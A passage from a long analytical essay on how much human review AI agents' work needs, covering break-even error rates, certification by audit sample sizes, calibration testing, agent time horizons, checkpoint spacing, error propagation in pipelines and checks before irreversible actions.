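| 0.3% | 0% | 13% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.2 |

If tasks are identical, all checking stops once the error rate falls to 1.7%. If they vary, the share worth checking falls gradually, from 88% at an error rate of 10% to 37% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. The drop is more sudden when tasks vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.5, nearly all tasks are worth checking at an error rate of 10%, but only 15% of them are at 1% and almost none at 0.1%. A firm that processes one kind of invoice should therefore see a sharper change than one that handles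 everything from meeting notes to contracts.

The tasks still worth checking are the ones where errors could cost the most. At an error rate of 1%, 37% of tasks are worth checking, and they account for 88% of the potential downstream cost. At 0.1%, only 3% are worth checking, but they account for 35% of it. As the agent improves, the total cost keeps falling, but losses from unchecked work rise at first, because more tasks go unchecked, and fall only once errors are rare enough.

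Wang and colleagues found a similar gradual pattern in a simulation of an agent whose software decides before each action whether to check the facts behind it. They kept the action and evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss from a mistake. The software checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases.

The effort of reviewing varies, as the stakes do, because some reviewers find defects faster than others and some tasks need less context before a review can start. When Huang and colleagues let task difficulty vary in their model and averaged over the tasks, the sharp boundaries between kinds of behaviour became smoother.

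A firm's total review hours could therefore fall smoothly either because reviewers spend a little less time on each output, as they should under the logarithmic law, or because they give most outputs the same ten minutes as before and skip the rest. Only records of individual reviews can distinguish the two cases, as the lookup counts did in Lijo's experiment.

### What could make many tasks switch together

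Checking declines gradually only if someone decides task by task whether to check and conditions change slowly. A new model can lower the error rate on thousands of tasks in one day. If it cuts the rate from 3% to 1%, the share of tasks worth checking in the example falls from 65% to 37% as soon as reviewers learn about it. Many firms build their agents on the same few models, so they could all have reason to cut back on checking in the same week.

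A company rule can remove this smoothing, so that review stops all at once even though the stakes vary between tasks. A rule such as "a person reviews everything the agent writes" is easy to follow because nobody has to estimate how much time each mistake would waste. But a firm that applies one rule to all its tasks has to go by the average time lost downstream to a mistake, which in this example is about 1,850 minutes, three times the median. It should then review everything until the error rate falls to about 0.54%, and nothing after that. At that point, reviewing everything and reviewing nothing each use ten minutes per task, counting both review time and time lost to mistakes. Deciding task by task would reduce this to about 4.5 minutes, with 23% of tasks still reviewed.

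The law can have the same effect even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose a firm bears the full cost of its agent's mistakes, and then a new liability rule moves nine-tenths of that cost to the agent's supplier. The firm then acts as if errors had become ten times rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the share of tasks it finds worth checking falls from 37% to 3%. The mistakes are as frequent and harmful as before, and more of them reach the people who use the work unless the supplier starts checking it. A rule that made the firm bear ten times the full loss would raise the share from 37% to 88%.

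Checking can also resume all at once. In Baudin's example of the supplier with three defects in a million parts, a single bad part in today's delivery is strong evidence that the supplier's process has gone wrong. He recommends reporting the problem and then inspecting every part until the factory is confident that the process has recovered. Similarly, a firm that sends out its agent's briefs unread could switch to reviewing every brief within a day of one serious mistake, even though the agent's average error rate over the past year had barely changed. To do this, it would need people who can still review the briefs.

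## The cost of proving that an agent can go unchecked

Before the analyst stops reading briefs, she has to certify that the agent's error rate is below q†, her checking break-even of 0.85%. To do so, she has to audit a sample of drafts thoroughly enough to find any errors in them.

### The rule of three

If the agent's error rate is q and its errors are independent, the chance that k audited drafts are all clean is (1 − q)ᵏ. A test at 95% confidence is one that an agent exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. Lijo sets (1 − q†)ᵏ equal to 0.05 and solves for k:

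$$k = \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q^\dagger)} \approx \frac{3}{q^\dagger}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 20 is almost exactly three and −ln(1 − q†) is close to q† when q† is small. For the brief, the requirement is 352 audited drafts without a defect. A limit ten times lower would require 3,534 such drafts.

The number of drafts in the test depends on the limit, not on the agent. If the agent improves while the stakes stay the same, the test still takes 352 drafts, but the agent passes more often. The test needs more drafts when the limit is tighter, for example because a mistake would do more harm.

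In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, so the rule puts its error rate below 2.1%. Given the costs in his instructions, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Certifying that the rate is below that threshold takes about 67 clean drafts, so he concludes that the review could have been skipped. He admits that counting all 140 drafts as independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of filings. If all the drafts from each set were right or wrong together, he would have had 20 independent results, and the bound would be 14%.

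### Good agents that fail the test

If an agent's error rate is 0.4%, less than half the limit, the analyst should send its briefs unread. But the chance that it produces the 352 clean drafts it needs to pass is only 0.996³⁵², or 24%. At an error rate of 0.2%, it would pass about half the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of 0.03%, which is 1/28 of the limit.

A longer test that allows a few defects gives good agents a better chance of passing. With about 560 drafts and one defect allowed, the agent with a 0.4% error rate passes 35% of the time. To raise that to about 80%, the analyst has to audit around 2,000 drafts and allow up to ten defects. An agent with an error rate at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

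She has to choose the length of the test in advance. If she restarts the count after every defect, even an agent with an error rate of 1%, which is too high, will eventually produce 352 clean drafts in a row, after about 3,300 drafts on average.

A similar problem arises when a firm uses the same audits to decide which kinds of task the agent does well and to measure how well it does them. Lijo gives an example in which the agent is right 80% of the time on every kind of task, and the firm audits ten drafts of each. By chance, the agent will get at least nine drafts right on about 38% of the kinds. If the firm labels these "reliable" and averages their scores, it will believe that the agent is right 93% of the time on them. The firm can remove this bias by using half of the audits to choose the kinds of task and the other half to measure the agent's accuracy on them.

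### Repaying the audits

Suppose each audit takes 25 minutes, long enough to find 99.3% of defects according to the search formula. Auditing 352 drafts then takes 147 hours. If the analyst would have reviewed each draft for ten minutes anyway, the extra work is 88 hours.

Once the agent has passed, she saves ten minutes of review per brief but lets more mistakes through. At a true error rate of 0.4%, a reviewed brief takes 10.4 minutes, including expected losses, and an unread one takes 2.4, so she saves a net eight minutes per brief. She recovers the time spent on the audits after about 660 unread briefs, or 1,100 if none of the audited drafts would have been reviewed otherwise. With the 2,000-draft test, she needs nearly 3,800 unread briefs.

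Certifying an agent takes longer when its mistakes do more damage. Certification takes 3/q† audits, each lasting 5κ minutes in this example, and q† is κ/(c − R). The total is therefore 15(c − R), or about 15 times the time saved by catching one mistake. For the brief, where catching a mistake saves ten hours, certification takes about 150 hours. If one mistake would lose 40 years of a person's work, certification would take about 600 years of work.

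The first audits provide most of the benefit because they rule out the agents that would do the most harm unchecked. For each error rate in the second column of the table, the last column shows how much time would be lost per brief, compared with the best possible review, if the analyst sent everything unread.

| Clean drafts, with no defects | Error rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Minutes lost per brief at that rate |
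|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 42 |
| 59 | 5% | 16 |
| 149 | 2% | 2.5 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 352 | 0.85% | 0 |

After 149 clean drafts, she can be fairly sure that leaving the agent unchecked would lose her at most two and a half minutes per brief. The other 203 audits take 85 hours and protect her only against that small loss.

If she only wants to minimise expected time, she can stop even earlier. Someone who initially thinks every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely should expect a rate of 1/(k + 2) after k clean drafts. That rate falls to 0.85% after 116 drafts, a third of the number needed for 95% confidence. The stricter standard makes more sense when the people who would bear the losses have no say in whether she checks.

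### Using ordinary reviews as audits

The analyst already reviews drafts, so she could count those reviews towards the 352. But any defects she misses make the agent look better than it is. If she finds a share s of defects, clean reviews show only that q × s is low, so she needs about 3/(q† × s) clean reviews. Her ten-minute review finds 86% of defects, so she needs 408.

That works only if she keeps reading each draft for ten minutes. Under the logarithmic law, at an error rate of 1% she reads each draft for only 50 seconds and finds 15% of the defects, so she would need about 2,300 clean reviews. Making the best use of her time on each draft therefore gives her very little evidence just when she is close to being able to stop checking. A better plan is to skim most drafts and audit a random few thoroughly.

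The correction also requires her to know s. She can estimate it by planting errors, but real errors may be harder to spot. And if she never notices a certain kind of mistake, she can't learn how often the agent makes it from clean reviews, however many she does. A second auditor with a different method might find some of these mistakes, for instance by working out the figures from the filings before looking at the draft.

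### Test miles and flight software

The best-known version of this argument is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles such cars would have to drive before they could be shown to be safe. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

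That test assumes a car that never kills anyone. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, proving that they were better at all would take about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the rate were only 5% lower, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20%, without comparing it to anything, would take 8.8 billion miles.

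Less serious failures are much easier to study because they are common. A test for reported crashes, which happened 190 times per 100 million miles, takes 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month. A firm can likewise certify quickly that its AI agent rarely makes formatting slips, but it learns little from this about how often the agent makes ruinous mistakes, unless the two rates are known to be correlated.

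Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove their cars are safe by driving them before they go on sale. Their calculation assumed 100 cars, more than any company then had, but a larger fleet would need less time. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. However, a company with that many cars has usually put them on public roads already, so the proof would come too late to inform that decision. If the company removes the safety drivers before it has the proof, it has to rely on other evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, focused tests and pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

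Software engineers faced the same problem earlier. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing of such software would take impractically long. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three means testing for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took up the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Two other kinds of evidence looked promising at the time. Butler and Finelli examined one of them, the trend in failures as programmers fix bugs, and found it insufficient. The other was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output most versions agree on, but this multiplies reliability only if the versions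 fail independently, which engineers can't take for granted. The same doubt applies when a firm has several copies of one AI model check each other.

Even a perfect track record is weaker evidence than it seems. If all error rates were equally likely to begin with, as assumed above, a system that has succeeded k times in a row has only about an even chance of succeeding in all of the next k. So 352 clean briefs are a good reason to expect few errors in the next 352, but the chance of at least one error is still about half.

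Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. A NASA page on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a program does, argues that life-critical systems need them because testing can't show that failure rates are low enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, showing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one important case, though probably not in all. He also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

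Most office work is far from these extremes. A firm that produces a few thousand similar briefs a year could establish a limit of 0.85%. But a person has to audit each brief, unlike flight software, which a computer can test around the clock. At 25 minutes per audit, certifying that an agent errs less than once in a million outputs would take about 1.25 million hours, or 600 people working for a year.

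### Agents that report their own confidence

An agent that reliably flagged its doubtful drafts would reduce the need for all this. Its confidence would have to be calibrated, meaning that of the drafts it gives a 99% chance of being right, 99% are right. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), an unreviewed April preprint by an independent researcher, argues that calibration gets harder to test as models improve.

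How much harder depends on what the auditor wants to know. Let ε be the model's error rate. Detecting that a model is miscalibrated by about as much as its error rate takes on the order of 1/ε checked answers, which grows at the same rate as the rule of three. Estimating how large the miscalibration is takes more. Wang shows that the error of the best estimate from m randomly chosen answers shrinks in proportion to

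$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor that the proof leaves open. L limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next. Bringing the estimate's error down to ε takes about L/ε² answers. With L = 1 and constants ignored, an error rate of 1% requires about 100 answers for detection and 10,000 for estimation. At 0.1%, the numbers are 1,000 and a million. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to sample, estimation also needs only about 1/ε.

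The claim that better models are harder to audit holds only if the auditor wants more precision as errors become rarer. If the auditor instead measures miscalibration to within a fixed one percentage point, the same formula gives about 100,000 answers at an error rate of 10% and 10,000 at 1%, so a better model is easier to audit. Whether the auditor needs the extra precision depends on the stakes, as it does for certification.

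Calibration is harder to measure than accuracy. Wang calculates that MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, can resolve the accuracy of a model that is wrong 16% of the time to 0.6 percentage points, but its calibration error only to 2.8 points.

Wang claims that evaluation without correct answers to compare against gives "zero information" about calibration. Wang's proof uses two hypothetical cases in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but is well calibrated in only one. Any estimate based on the outputs alone must therefore be badly wrong in at least one case. This is sound as a worst case, and it is a good reason not to certify an agent based only on its own answers and confidence. But it doesn't show that a model's confidence is useless in practice, and in Wang's data, models were more often right when they were more confident. The proof also doesn't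 apply to an AI reviewer that looks up figures in a filing, because the reviewer has correct answers to compare against.

The supporting experiment is weak. Wang tested whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap and found no significant relation in most cases. But some of the results, such as a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, imply that the calculation used only three groups of answers, which is too few to detect much. The error rates also start at about 4%, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when errors are rare. One model has an error rate of 100% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would get half the questions right, so there looks to be a fault in how the experiment read the model's answers.

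The preprint also claims that the number of answers needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of steps in an AI pipeline. If each step can double the sharpness L, ten steps could multiply the number of answers needed by 1,024. This is again a worst case, because the theorem gives the most that L can grow, and real steps may increase it less or even reduce it. Apart from simulations, the evidence is one pipeline of two models, where L was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for the first model alone. But the interval for the first model runs from 1.13 to 3.02, and the second model had an L of 2.45 on its own, so the difference could be mostly noise. Choosing which answers to sample removes L from the formula, which also removes the exponential growth.

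To test finished work, the analyst needs 352 clean briefs whether the agent takes two steps or two hundred to write each one, though a longer task usually takes longer to audit.

### What voids a certificate

A certificate covers only the agent and the kind of work that the analyst audited. When the agent's maker replaces the underlying model, the old audits are evidence about a system she no longer uses. The new model is probably better on average, but it may be worse at her task. An office that produces 20 briefs a week needs 18 weeks to audit 352 of them and another 33 to recover the time. If the maker changes the model every six months, the office never breaks even. It could ask for the right to keep the old version for longer. It could also save the audited requests with their correct figures, run the new version on those requests, and have a program compare the figures in minutes. That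 would catch a model that has become worse at old work, but it can't replace audits of new work.

An agent's overall error rate can rise simply because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of ordinary briefs wrong, but 5% of those on companies that have corrected their earlier accounts. If the second kind makes up 5% of the work, the overall error rate is 0.44%, well below the limit. If it grows to 20%, the rate rises to 1.16%, and the analyst should be checking again. Her 352 audits would have included only about 18 of the difficult briefs. To certify the difficult briefs separately, she would have to audit about 7,000 briefs if she sampled at random, so it is much quicker to select the difficult ones deliberately.

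Gradual change is harder to notice. Wang suggests giving each audit an expiry date, calculated by dividing the error the user can tolerate by the speed at which the system drifts, though measuring that speed also takes audits. Wang estimates that an audit could stay valid for months in medical AI and for hours in financial trading.

The analyst can instead keep auditing a random share of briefs after she stops reviewing the rest. If she audits one in 20 and the agent starts making mistakes, an average of 19 faulty briefs will go out before she finds one. That average is the same whether the new error rate is 1% or 30%, because each faulty brief has the same one-in-20 chance of being audited, but at a lower rate she takes longer to find one. At ten hours lost per mistake, the 19 faulty briefs waste 190 hours. Auditing one brief in five would cut that to 40.

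## Long tasks and the spacing of checks

A certificate for one-page briefs doesn't carry over to 50-page reports, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The agent then completes n steps without an error with probability

$$(1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en).$$

When e is small, the share of tasks an agent gets wrong depends almost entirely on en, the average number of errors per task. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps gets 9.6% of ten-step tasks wrong. If its maker cuts e to 0.1% and people respond by giving it 100-step tasks, it gets 9.5% of those wrong.

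The analyst may then have to check as much per page as before. Suppose she moves from one-page briefs to ten-page reports, and the agent writing the reports makes a tenth as many errors per page. About 10% of the reports still contain a defect. If a defect takes ten times as long to find in a report and does ten times as much damage, her best review time is 123 minutes per report, or 12.3 minutes per page, the same as for the briefs. If a defect does no more damage in a report than in a brief, searching ten pages for it is hardly worthwhile, and her best review time falls to about eight minutes for the whole report.

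### The half-life of an agent

METR rates agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task on which they succeed half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. One would expect this if a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole.

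Under this model, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted 32%, given the noise.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has not closed since. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a November preprint, uses newer METR data that include ten models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For nine of them, the fitted 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In an older release of the data, GPT-5's fitted 80% horizon is 29% of its 50% horizon. For an agent to succeed four times out of five, its tasks therefore need to be about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, or shorter.

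Most work needs more than 80% reliability, and estimates at that level depend heavily on which curve one fits. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). If k is one, this is Ord's half-life model. If k is below one, the hazard (the chance of failing in the next minute) falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for the AI models and 0.37 for people. The table applies three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with the 80% horizon set at a quarter of the 50% horizon.

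| Success rate needed | Half-life model | Log-logistic curve | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 67 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right at 99% reliability, and Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". A firm that needs 99% reliability would do better to audit its own short tasks than to extrapolate from a 50% horizon.

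### Whether agents get safer as they go

The curves don't establish that the hazard falls within a task, which would make an agent that has survived the first hour less likely to fail in the second and let people check early and relax later. They come from comparing different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on 41% of four-hour tasks. If its half-life were the same on all tasks, that result would imply 17% success on eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 29%, because nearly all of its successes on long tasks come from the easier half. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can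 rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. Succeeding twice is harder than that if the hazard falls, and easier if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model for which the data showed a falling hazard. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older release and for nine of ten strong models in the newer one, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which METR's data can't confirm because they never include the same task at two lengths. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore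 weak, but a manager still has no good reason to check less closely in the second half of a task.

One reason the hazard could rise is that an agent has to keep track of more and more text. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. With parameters they chose for plausibility, its error rate per step is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Starting a fresh agent every few steps avoids this, but each new agent has only a summary of the earlier work. They ran such a task with one model and measured the effects of both the growing text and the handoffs. By their measurements, a relay of agents taking five steps each should beat a single agent on tasks longer than about ten steps, and it did at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They didn't run a task short enough to test the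 ten-step threshold.

### How often to stop and check

A person can check a long task at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and send the agent back to the last point where the work was correct if something is wrong. In 1974, J. W. Young worked out a rule for spacing similar checkpoints in long computer jobs, where saving progress takes time and a crash destroys everything since the last save.

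Suppose a check takes as much effort as C steps of work and happens every k steps. Checks then add C/k to the effort per step. An error occurs with probability e per step and wastes half a stretch on average, since it is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks. This adds ek/2. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{e}}, \qquad \text{overhead} = \sqrt{2Ce}.$$

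With C = 5 and an error rate of 1% per step, the agent should stop for a check every 32 steps, and checks and repeated work add 32% to the job. At an error rate of 0.01%, it should stop every 316 steps, and checks and repeated work add about 3%, so a hundredfold drop in the error rate reduces the added work only tenfold.

Young's rule fits a computer that stops when it crashes. An agent that makes a mistake usually carries on, and nobody notices until the next check, so it has to redo the whole stretch instead of half of it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact cost for this case. Each completed step takes an average of

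$$\left(1+\frac{C}{k}\right)(1-e)^{-k}$$

steps of effort, and when errors are rare the best interval is about √(C/e), without Young's factor of two.

| Error rate per step | Interval, error noticed at once | Overhead | Interval, error noticed at the check | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 steps | 32% | 20 steps | 53% |
| 0.1% | 100 steps | 10% | 68 steps | 15% |
| 0.01% | 316 steps | 3.2% | 221 steps | 4.5% |

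Longer tasks can cancel the saving here too. By Young's rule, a 100-step task at an error rate of 1% needs about three checks, a 1,000-step task at 0.1% needs ten, and a 10,000-step task at 0.01% needs 32. The number of checks per task stays the same only if the error rate falls a hundredfold each time tasks become ten times as long.

Small departures from the best interval waste little time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares Young's rule with practice in the training of a language model on 504 processors, where a failure occurred about every 56 hours and a save took about half a minute or less. In the last phase, the engineers saved every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the best interval. Saves and lost work took up 1.82% of the time, when the best interval would have taken 1.72%. In earlier phases, the intervals were about three times the best length, and lost work alone took 2% to 3%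 of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested their version on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 sums, each starting from the previous answer. The model got 4.9% of the steps wrong, and without checks it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, it finished 99 of 100 and used the equivalent of 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as predicted. When they counted each check as one, four or 16 steps, the intervals that used the fewest total steps, among those they tried, were four, eight and 16 steps respectively, again as predicted. The check was a short program that computed the right answer directly, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that people could check an agent's work as reliably.

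### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that a check takes the same effort however long the stretch it covers. That is roughly true of glancing at a final result, but not of reading everything the agent wrote. If the effort is proportional to the length of the stretch, Zhao and colleagues show that it is best to check after every step, because longer stretches save no reading and put more work at risk. If reading takes a quarter as long as doing the work, the overhead never falls below 25%, however rare errors become. Only the overhead from the fixed part of each check shrinks with the square root of the error rate. Automatic correction at every step avoids the problem because the reading then takes little effort.

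In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of eight to 16 steps. They checked either only at the end or also at intermediate points chosen by a model similar to Young's. When they found an error, they went through the steps one by one to locate it, and the agent redid the rest. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

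Each intermediate check took 38% less time on average than a check in the other condition, because people only had to think about the most recent steps. This suggests that the time a real check takes is somewhere between fixed and proportional to the number of steps checked. The time saved was largely waiting time, since the agent's own work took up 78% of the time. Someone who did other work while the agent ran would have saved less. Six of every seven trials contained an error, but only about two-thirds of such tasks would at the accuracies the researchers assumed. With more reliable agents, intermediate checks would save time less often.

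People also miss errors at checkpoints. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people each supervised real agents on five tasks, and in five of the 40 trials they failed to identify an error. Some had noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself. After a missed error, the checkpoint is no longer safe to return to, and any work the agent builds on it may be wrong.

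The rule also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. According to an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent sent back to the last checkpoint may therefore repeat its mistake, and a person then has to explain the mistake or fix it, as people did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

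Finally, C depends on how the agent's time compares with the checker's. If the agent takes a step in seconds for a fraction of a cent, five minutes of a person's attention may be worth 500 steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, the best interval is then about 500 steps, and 39% of the stretches fail. Having a cheap agent redo that much work can make sense if it saves the checker's time.

The best places for checks depend on where errors are likely. If e is constant, equal spacing is best. Equal spacing also helps people trace a fault to its source, provided that the evidence fades equally fast at every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives an example with 20 steps and three intermediate checks, in which the worst-case error in locating the fault was 0.41 with equal spacing and 0.69 to 0.77 with the alternative spacings. If e rises as it does in Anchan and Sen's illustration, the best interval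 shrinks from about 20 steps at the start to three by the hundredth transaction. Starting a fresh agent at each checkpoint would keep the interval longer.

### Checking part of a long document

A reviewer may have time to check only a few of the claims in a long report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much she learns if all the claims she checks are right. In their main example, half of all documents contain no false claims and the other half contain exactly two. She picks claims at random and never misjudges one. She has to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80, before a document that passes has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims. For a 90% chance, she has to check seven out of ten, or 53 out of 80.

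A faulty document passes only if she checks neither false claim. The chance of that is roughly the square of the share of claims she leaves unchecked, so she has to check about half of the claims, whatever the document's length. If she checks only five of 80 claims, a faulty document passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that the document is clean from 50% to just 53%.

Two false claims in ten is an error rate of 20%, while two in 80 is 2.5%. The writer of the longer document makes errors at one-eighth the rate, but the reviewer still has to check eight times as many claims. If the longer document also had a 20% error rate, five checks would be almost as informative as for the short one: a pass would mean a 76% chance that the document was clean, compared with 82%. Spot checks are therefore least informative when a long document has few errors.

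The figure of 40 depends on the assumption that half of the documents are faulty. If nine in ten were clean, every document would meet the 80% target before any checking. Bańka and Chudziak's simulations closely matched their formula, but this was to be expected because they assembled the documents from fact-checking datasets in which every claim already had a label. A reviewer who knows which claims are risky can do better than random sampling, and one who doesn't could ask for a shorter report.

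### Errors that later steps inherit

In many firms' workflows, one agent's output is the next one's input, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each stage introduces a new error with probability g. A check catches an error inherited from the previous stage with probability ρ. If a share m of the work is corrupted at one stage, the share at the next is

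$$g + (1-g)(1-\rho)\,m,$$

and over a long chain it settles at

$$m^* = \frac{g}{g+\rho-g\rho}.$$

Without checks, ρ is zero and all of the work is eventually corrupted, however small g is, though this can take a long time. When g is 1%, corruption reaches 18% of the work after 20 stages and 63% after 100.

Even a poor check prevents most of this. If it catches 10% of inherited errors at each stage, the corrupted share never exceeds about 9%. At 50% it settles at 2%, and at 90% at 1.1%. Weak checks help this much because an error missed at one stage can be caught at any later one, so a longer chain doesn't need a higher catch rate. But even perfect checks leave 1% of the work corrupted, because they cover only the work each stage receives, not the errors that stage adds. Once the checks are decent, lowering the share much further requires reducing g or checking the final output separately.

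The model understates the work of fixing an error caught late, because it treats the output as clean as soon as a check catches the error. In practice, if a check at the 12th stage finds that the third used the wrong quarter, someone has to redo the third stage and the eight after it. The model also assumes that checks succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of agents built on the same AI model. Anand and Singh tested their formulas only in simulations and say that the results aren't evidence about real systems.

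### Actions that can't be undone

Returning to a checkpoint is possible only if the agent's steps can be reversed. If the agent is about to pay an invoice, email a client or delete the only copy of a file, the check has to come first. After k unchecked steps, the chance that something has already gone wrong is about ek, so a check before the irreversible step is worthwhile if ek times the resulting loss is more than C. With an error rate of 0.01%, 200 unchecked steps and a check that takes as much work as five steps, the loss has to exceed 250 steps of work. If the error rate falls tenfold, the loss has to exceed 2,500 steps.

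Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, but haven't tested the idea. The best argument for these checks is that the accuracy estimate comes mostly from ordinary steps. An agent that clicks the right button 99.99% of the time may still be much worse at deciding whether to delete a database, and few firms have seen it make that decision often enough to know.

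If firms applied the same rule to every irreversible step, these steps would soon determine how often people check. By Anthropic's figure, 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or one in 125. With C = 5, a check before each one adds 4% to the work. This is more than the 3.2% overhead Young's rule gives at an error rate of 0.01%, and it doesn't shrink as agents improve. Many of these actions are probably trivial, so a firm could save most of that effort by requiring checks only where a mistake would be serious.

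An agent can also make more of its actions reversible by copying a file before deleting it, booking a refundable fare or saving its emails as drafts. If it leaves all the irreversible steps until the end, one check can cover them together. This doesn't work when the agent needs the result of one of them before it can continue, such as a supplier's reply to an order. Some harm can be repaired afterwards. A client who received a wrong figure can get a correction, and a traveller with the wrong flight can pay to change it. The downstream cost, c, is then the cost of the repair.

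## Checking by tests, proofs and other models

A short program can check every step in a chain of sums using almost no compute, because it can calculate the right answer itself. Few tasks can be checked this way. Most automatic checks cover only part of what a person would look for, and the time people still spend checking depends mainly on the part these checks miss.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

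Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. An AI model could produce a hundred faulty proofs before a sound one, and nobody would have to read the faulty ones. A higher error rate therefore means more computer time but hardly any more checking by people.

People still have to read the theorem's statement, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in code, which may not be the theorem anyone had in mind. For example, if a definition accidentally excludes every interesting case, the theorem may be true for trivial reasons. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) adds that the code may assume extra axioms or use shortcuts that leave a step unchecked. It discusses ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026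 in a 249-page document. A reader who trusts Lean has to check only the formal statements of those results, not the whole document.

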